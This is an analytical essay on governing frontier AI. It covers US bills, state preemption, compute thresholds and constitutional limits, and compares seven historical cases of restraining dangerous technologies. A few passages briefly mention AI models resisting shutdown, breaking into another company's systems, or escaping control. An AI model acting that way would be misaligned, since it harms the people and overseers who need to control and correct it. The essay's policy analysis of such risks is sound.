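Both bills leave this power to one official. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model on these grounds only by the Secretary's order, and Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency from suspending one. A Secretary who serves a president opposed to slowing down might never use the power.

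Both bills also require the danger to be close. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". In September Amodei was worried about what a more capable swarm of agents might do in 6 to 12 months, and a company could argue that a risk that far off isn't impending. Either bill would give the government a useful emergency brake, but neither would set the pace of development as Amodei's November essay proposed.

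The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would pause advanced AI development without requiring an official to find anything wrong with a particular model. The pause would last until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence partly by what a model can do, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. If one of these abilities were enough, the bill would ban some models that people use today, because AI already speeds up AI research and OpenAI's models have already broken into another company's systems.

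Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. It would help most against an attack still under way. It would come too late for an accident that did all its harm at once, and it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

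### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That makes a hearing for these bills much more likely. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need 4 Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, so supporters would probably have to draft a bill that he would accept.

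Congress is also divided over whether federal law should override (preempt) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A third attempt, in the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

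In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the draft, argues that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China catch up, and Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that states have protected the public while Congress stalled. The patchwork is a real burden, but states can reduce it while keeping their laws. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least as strict, and Davis Polk describes a similar provision in New York.

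A federal emergency order would add a power that California does not have, so giving up some state rules for it could be a good bargain, but not if the federal rules then became outdated and states couldn't add to them. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add audits for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on the question.

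### Compute or company size

Each of these laws must identify the developers it applies to before anyone knows which models are dangerous. Most use training compute to do this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1.7 trillion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens requires about 10^26 FLOP.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target companies rather than individual models, based for instance on how much a company spends each year on AI research. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The model gained much of its ability by reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming,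 yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Compute is also hard to count. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a law has to settle whether to count the compute used to produce that text. It also has to settle whether to count failed runs and experiments that add nothing. Models might eventually keep learning while customers use them, which would leave no clear end to training. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but it does not mention text written by other models. Companies that could save money by staying just under the threshold would have reason to choose the lowest count.

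A compute threshold, however, can impose a duty before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. Company size can also be a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products has no revenue, so it would escape SB 53's main duties however powerful its model was, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

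Most of the American proposals combine the two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a company as a large developer only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold, spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and taken in more than $50 million. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework and the audits. Anthropic's June framework would require either high revenue or high research spending, so it would cover that laboratory if its models were large enough.

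Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so the department may one day want to regulate a model below the threshold and would then need Congress to lower it.

### Would the Constitution allow approval before release?

If the government blocked a model, its developer could claim that the model itself, or the act of publishing its weights, is speech protected by the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government forbids speech before it happens.

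Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this claim would probably fail. The closest precedent they cite is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to a rule requiring him to get a licence to export his encryption program. In the 1990s, a district court agreed that his source code was speech, because people use code to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court did not extend this to the machine-readable version, and the case never settled the law. Weights look more like the machine-readable version, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author meant. But researchers do study open weights, and a court might give that more importance than Mark and Scher do. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrict AI development.

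Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to require approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court said that a state could license films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft comes close to this because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge first. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker safeguard because the company has to bring the challenge, but it limits how long an order lasts and makes the Secretary justify it.

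A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which survives only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be hard to prove about a paper on more efficient training. This matters for the strictest form of limit because Barnett's plan for preventing dangerous AI includes restrictions on research that makes compute thresholds less effective.

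Mark and Scher see slow administration as a bigger obstacle to pre-release approval than free speech. A federal agency can't create such a system by itself, since courts expect Congress to authorize anything so important. Once Congress has done so, the agency must publish draft rules, take comments and answer them. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, and gives developers at least a year after it becomes law to publish their frameworks. It puts a new Under Secretary in charge, a post it creates in its list of definitions. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out how much work the Under Secretary would have, from writing the rules and licensing the verifiers to reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

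## Which dangerous technologies have rules held back?

No government is known to have used an AI law to stop a dangerous model, so the best evidence on whether rules can restrain a technology comes from older technologies. Seven have a record long enough to examine, ranging from the atomic bomb, which takes rare material and large factories, to encryption software, which anyone could copy.

### Nuclear weapons

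In the early 1960s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, recounts that a month earlier Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By the end of 1973 China had tested a bomb and Israel had almost certainly built one. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built six weapons and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

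At the start of 2026, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons between them, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and 10 ended up with usable weapons. Those 10 are the nine current nuclear states and South Africa.

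The main controls on nuclear weapons apply to the material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Enriching it that far takes thousands of centrifuges, while plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from spent fuel. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep account of their nuclear material. The inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth, which they put at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA applied such controls in 190 states in 2024.

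No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. That record makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it is, because a member can withdraw before building a weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

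Knowledge proved much harder to contain than material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took home its centrifuge designs, which helped Pakistan build the weapons it tested in 1998. Khan's network then sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and had a factory in Malaysia make parts to order. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Libya had bought plans for centrifuges and a bomb but never got an enrichment plant working, while Iran did so nearly two decades after its first purchases.

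Iran also shows how far inspection depends on politics. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that the stock is still unaccounted for and that inspectors visited only a single undamaged power station in the last quarter. The inspectors had measured the uranium well before the strikes, but they had no power to stop Iran from accumulating it.

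It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs. Lavoy describes a 1985 American intelligence memorandum that attributed the slower spread mainly to weaker incentives than analysts had once assumed, but also credited the nonproliferation rules that the two superpowers enforced together. Countries that don't want the bomb are also the most likely to sign a treaty against it, so comparing members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect. Statistical studies have reached different answers, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can answer the question at all. The forecasts also need some discounting, since Kennedy made his while arguing for a test ban.

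### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work such as making vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected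 in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Even inspectors might have missed a biological weapons program, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a country that destroys its stock can regrow it from a single vial. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would miss violations and expose companies' secrets.

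The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong example for sceptics of AI treaties, because the Soviet Union used it as cover for a secret weapons programme after the United States had destroyed its own germ weapons. But the Soviet Union got little identifiable benefit from cheating. The United States also gave up little by complying. It had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, largely because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. A country that secretly built a much more capable AI system than its rivals might gain far more than the Soviet Union did.

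The ban probably strengthened the stigma, since no government now admits to having such weapons, though nobody knows how many have them in secret. The US government says it believes that Russia still runs an offensive programme, but the treaty gives the US no way to inspect.

### Chemical weapons

Unlike the biological treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve gas have civilian uses. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has.

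In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, eleven years after its final deadline. That completed the destruction of every declared stock, more than 72,000 tonnes from eight countries.

Syria was one of the eight. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400, in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a year later chlorine killed 43 in Douma. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for both attacks. Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council, and the convention's members eventually suspended Syria's right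 to vote.

Inspectors had destroyed the chemical weapons Syria declared, but it had kept others hidden. They also couldn't remove its chlorine, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine as a weapon but allows countries to treat water with it. Still, the agreement removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country in civil war, and none of the later attacks killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. It is reasonable to think the removal helped, though nobody can show what the government would have done with those chemicals.

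The large stockpiles of chemical weapons were easier to give up than their size suggests. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive gas, and a change of wind can blow it back over the side that released it. Generals had lost much of their interest in chemical weapons by the time the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993, and the convention has never required a great power to give up a weapon it thought it needed.

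### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Members tightened the treaty repeatedly. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

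The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying CFCs, and later many products containing them, from countries that hadn't joined. Those countries lost more of their export market with each new member. Without the trade ban, a country could free-ride on the others' cuts, but the ban made joining the better choice once enough others had joined, as in a stag hunt. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into projects that convert factories in the poorer ones.

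Industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation until 1986, then supported international limits. It was working on substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices once the law had removed the cheaper CFCs.

Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air downwind. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

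The phase-out of CFCs is the most complete success of the seven, but CFCs were easy to give up. Other gases cool a refrigerator just as well, and a country that stopped using CFCs didn't give a rival a military or economic lead. The main family of substitutes turned out to warm the climate, so members added a separate agreement in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked laboratories everywhere to stop giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop splicing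 in DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals.

The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous ones.

The scientists' agreement became a binding rule in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The NIH prohibited a few experiments and sorted the others into four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with airlocks. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but a company spending its own money could ignore them.

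Scientists began breaking the rules soon after the research became valuable. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and started again with approved material. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules substantially, as experience suggested that the early fears had been overstated. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

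People who favour a pause in AI development mention Asilomar more than any other precedent, and it shows that scientists can stop promising work before anyone gets hurt. But the conditions for restraint were unusually good. A small community of researchers did the work, most of them knew each other, and most depended on public money. Genentech, the first company to build its business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. The danger also seems to have been small, so the pause can't show that rules would have contained a large one.

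### Heritable human gene editing

Editing an embryo's genes also changes the genes of any descendants. By 2020, more than 70 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of this use.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. Doctors could already protect such children simply and reliably by washing the father's sperm. The editing was also sloppy. It did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance and may have left some of the girls' cells unchanged.

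Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting gene-edited human embryos since 2003, but they set no serious penalty. The scientist He Jiankui recruited couples for the procedure and, according to the court, used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not raise an alarm. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues. By then three children had been born from edited embryos. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a sentence of up to seven years.

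The rule failed to prevent the births, but the punishment seems to have done more to deter others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, then held off when his country's health ministry called it premature. No one has publicly claimed another birth from an edited embryo. There could have been one in secret, because a fertility clinic would need little special equipment to edit an embryo and the child would look like any other.

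Weak demand has made the prohibition easier to keep. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one, which is safer than editing. The prohibition would be harder to keep if editing became reliable and parents began to want it for other reasons. In 2025 investors gave an American startup, Preventive, about $30 million to study embryo editing, though the company said it would not try to create a child unless research showed that it could do so safely.

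### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could freely sell abroad only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used idle university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

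In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave the public encryption governments could not easily break. Friends put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's full source code as a book, because the export rules covered software but not books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program.

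In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held a spare copy of each key so that they could decrypt them. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the government's access, and hardly anyone bought the chip. By 1999 companies in 35 other countries were offering more than 800 encryption products, and American firms complained that the export rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anybody. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a single review. The attempt to limit cryptography mostly failed, though Homeland Security Newswire mentions it alongside Asilomar as if both were examples of managing a new risk.

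The export rule did delay the spread of strong encryption somewhat. Anyone determined to use it could get PGP, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and for several years the international versions of popular American web browsers came with weak keys. That probably made it easier for intelligence agencies to read foreign traffic. The rule also left behind a security flaw. In 2015, fifteen years after the rule ended, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export" keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

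Of the seven cases, this one is closest to an AI model whose weights are already public, since neither a prosecution nor a change in the law can bring the copies back. The resemblance is much weaker before a model exists, because one programmer could write PGP at home, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Strong encryption shields criminals, but it also protects bank accounts, medical records and dissidents, so the public gained a lot when the controls failed. The public would gain far less from the free spread of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

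### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Seven well-known cases are not a fair sample, because people remember dangerous technologies that arrived and treaties that failed, and tend to forget weapons that were never built. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes this point in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. *Paths Untaken* includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, and an early Soviet version of the internet. It also describes how English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

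Maas has gathered about 160 candidates for this list, and says many need much more analysis. He thinks the true number of cases is probably higher, since a quietly dropped project may leave no public record. Historians may also assume an abandoned technology could never have worked.

But a technology can disappear for reasons unrelated to restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and a committee stopped the Soviet internet. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate, and finds that only in "a few cases" did actors hold back out of real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. Those are the cases that matter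 for AI regulation, and nobody has yet established how many of the 160 are of this kind.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. This excludes projects that people dropped merely because they cost too much. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that AI Impacts has investigated. It also names CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible examples that the group has not examined.

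*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes three technologies that have been held back. The first is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. The second is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States multiplied the cost of building a plant by ten. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved by the usual route.

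In all three cases, limits on use also slowed improvement. Builders of nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but that is partly because they oppose the experiments that would test it. Korzekwa also notes that a regulator takes the blame for approving something harmful but gets little credit for approving something good, so it tends to refuse. This helps explain how an agency can block a technology worth billions. It also supports the complaint that regulation does more harm than good, since Korzekwa counts thousands of lives lost to delay in both nuclear power and vaccines.

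Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt these cases is that he can't say whether the temptation to go ahead was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A vaccine that arrives a month sooner saves many lives, but its maker may not earn much more from it, and much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could.

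AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also concludes that rules stop new inventions much more easily than they stop the spread of existing ones. That fits the history of encryption and of Khan's network, but most of AI Impacts' evidence comes from cases chosen because somebody had held back. A fair test would start from every technology that someone tried to restrict and count the failures as well. Bleek's count of nuclear programmes comes closest because it includes countries whether or not they built a bomb, but it can include only programmes that have come to light.

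## What separates the successes from the failures?

Seven cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they suggest seven conditions that make it easier to restrain a technology. None of these conditions is necessary, because some of the rules worked even though several were missing.

### Who can build it, and who would notice

Rules are easier to enforce on a technology that needs something scarce, like a nuclear bomb, than on one that doesn't, like the encryption program PGP. Enforcement also depends on which step the rule covers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare a ban on producing the material for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Producing the material is slow and requires large reactors or enrichment plants, of which there are few, so inspectors know where to look. Turning it into a weapon is quick, could take place at many military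 bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to intrude much further to have the same chance of catching a cheat. For AI, the corresponding choice is between regulating the chips that train a model and regulating what people do with the finished weights.

Having few capable actors also helps, because each additional one might go ahead when the others hold back. Small groups can agree quickly, as biologists did in 1974 when they paused their DNA experiments. But a few large companies can fight a proposed law effectively.

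Other parties have to notice a breach soon enough to respond. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to reveal a breach. The same governments failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

AI is closer to aircraft in this respect, because the same methods produce both harmless and dangerous models. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that Maas is skeptical of bans on AI techniques for a similar reason and would rather focus on capabilities. Limits on capabilities better separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but finding a capability requires testing the model, so only people with access to the model can detect a breach.

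### What it costs to comply

People give up a technology more readily when a substitute provides most of the benefit, as other gases did for CFCs and embryo testing does for gene editing. With AI, how much people lose depends on what the law forbids. A developer that removes a model's ability to help with biological weapons can still sell it to accountants and programmers, but a law that capped general ability would take away much of what those customers pay for.

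The penalty for a breach also has to outweigh the gain, as in the game between two laboratories. A government can fine a company or imprison its managers, but no court can do the same to a state. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states usually enforce arms agreements through reciprocity, meaning that if one side cheats, the other stops complying. This threat works against a slow build-up of missiles, but it is weaker if the first side to cheat might win a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.

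People accept restraint more easily when they fear being harmed themselves. The biologists of 1974 would have been among the first infected by a dangerous bacterium from their laboratories, whereas PGP's users had nothing to fear from it. An AI model that escapes control threatens its developer along with everybody else, while a model that helps a stranger make a weapon mostly threatens other people. Developers are therefore likely to support rules against loss of control more willingly than rules against misuse.

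These conditions can make up for each other. Complying is the better choice if the expected penalty, plus any harm the violator would suffer from the technology itself, is larger than the gain from cheating. Scarce inputs, few actors and visible breaches raise the chance of detection, while good substitutes reduce the gain. Weak demand also reduces the gain, which has helped protect the ban on implanting edited embryos even though it would be easy to break in secret.

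### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control agreements are rare, when two rivals could keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and both save money. Weapons took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough inspection could remove that fear, but that the other things inspectors would see are an obstacle to agreement.

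In their model, one state might arm and a rival monitors it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a secret programme costs the first state 1 a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon. Getting the weapon would leave the state 50 better off than if the rival caught it and ended the deal. A year of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4.

To discourage cheating, the rival can offer a reward for complying, such as an end to sanctions. It can offer at most what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race, say 20. A state that cheats loses the reward if monitors find the unfinished programme, or if the weapon works, because the state will then reveal it. If monitors find the programme with probability *t*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *t* reaches about 11%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency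 requirement. If the state could work faster, with a 20% chance of success each year, the minimum would be about 31%.

The security requirement limits how much inspection a state can allow, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Above some level of access, the rival gains more by using this knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose that level is *t* = 25%. The slower state can then agree to any level of inspection between 11% and 25%. The faster state can't reach a deal, because its rival needs 31%, which is more than the faster state can safely allow.

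If inspections revealed nothing valuable beyond whether each side was complying, a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would keep the two sides' relative strength the same as it would be without a deal, and save both of them money. If satellites or spies can provide the minimum monitoring a deal needs, as spies did with battleships, neither side has to let inspectors in.

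The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows two rivals agreeing on a level of inspection between the minimum and the maximum. It eliminated all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories with stealth and radar secrets.

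In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for close inspection of only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the monitoring was good enough. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

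Iraq never reached such an agreement. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm this from outside, because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal it. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had also placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

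Iraq therefore obstructed the inspections that could have cleared it. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing inspection is poor evidence of guilt when the inspectors could seriously harm the refuser in other ways.

Coe and Vaynman's account fits these cases well, but other explanations fit some of them too. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that arms control fails because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset the existing order. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says we have to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before we can design inspections. The INF Treaty can't settle which explanation is right. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks, so Soviet aims changed at about the same time as the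 inspection plan. But the treaty does count against Trachtenberg's stronger claim that opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible, unless Soviet aims had already changed completely by 1987.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections made that trust harder to establish. METR's restricted access at Anthropic is a small version of this idea.

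### Acting early enough, and knowing enough

The last condition is that the rule comes before the technology has spread. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Once everybody could see the pollution, changing the car was very hard.

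The Collingridge dilemma puts two of the conditions in conflict. Developers are more willing to hold back once they fear a harm, but evidence of it may come only after the technology has spread. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

Two of the historical cases show that the dilemma doesn't always hold. The early rules on DNA experiments were easy to relax once the danger looked smaller, and substitutes made the phase-out of CFCs affordable even though it came late.

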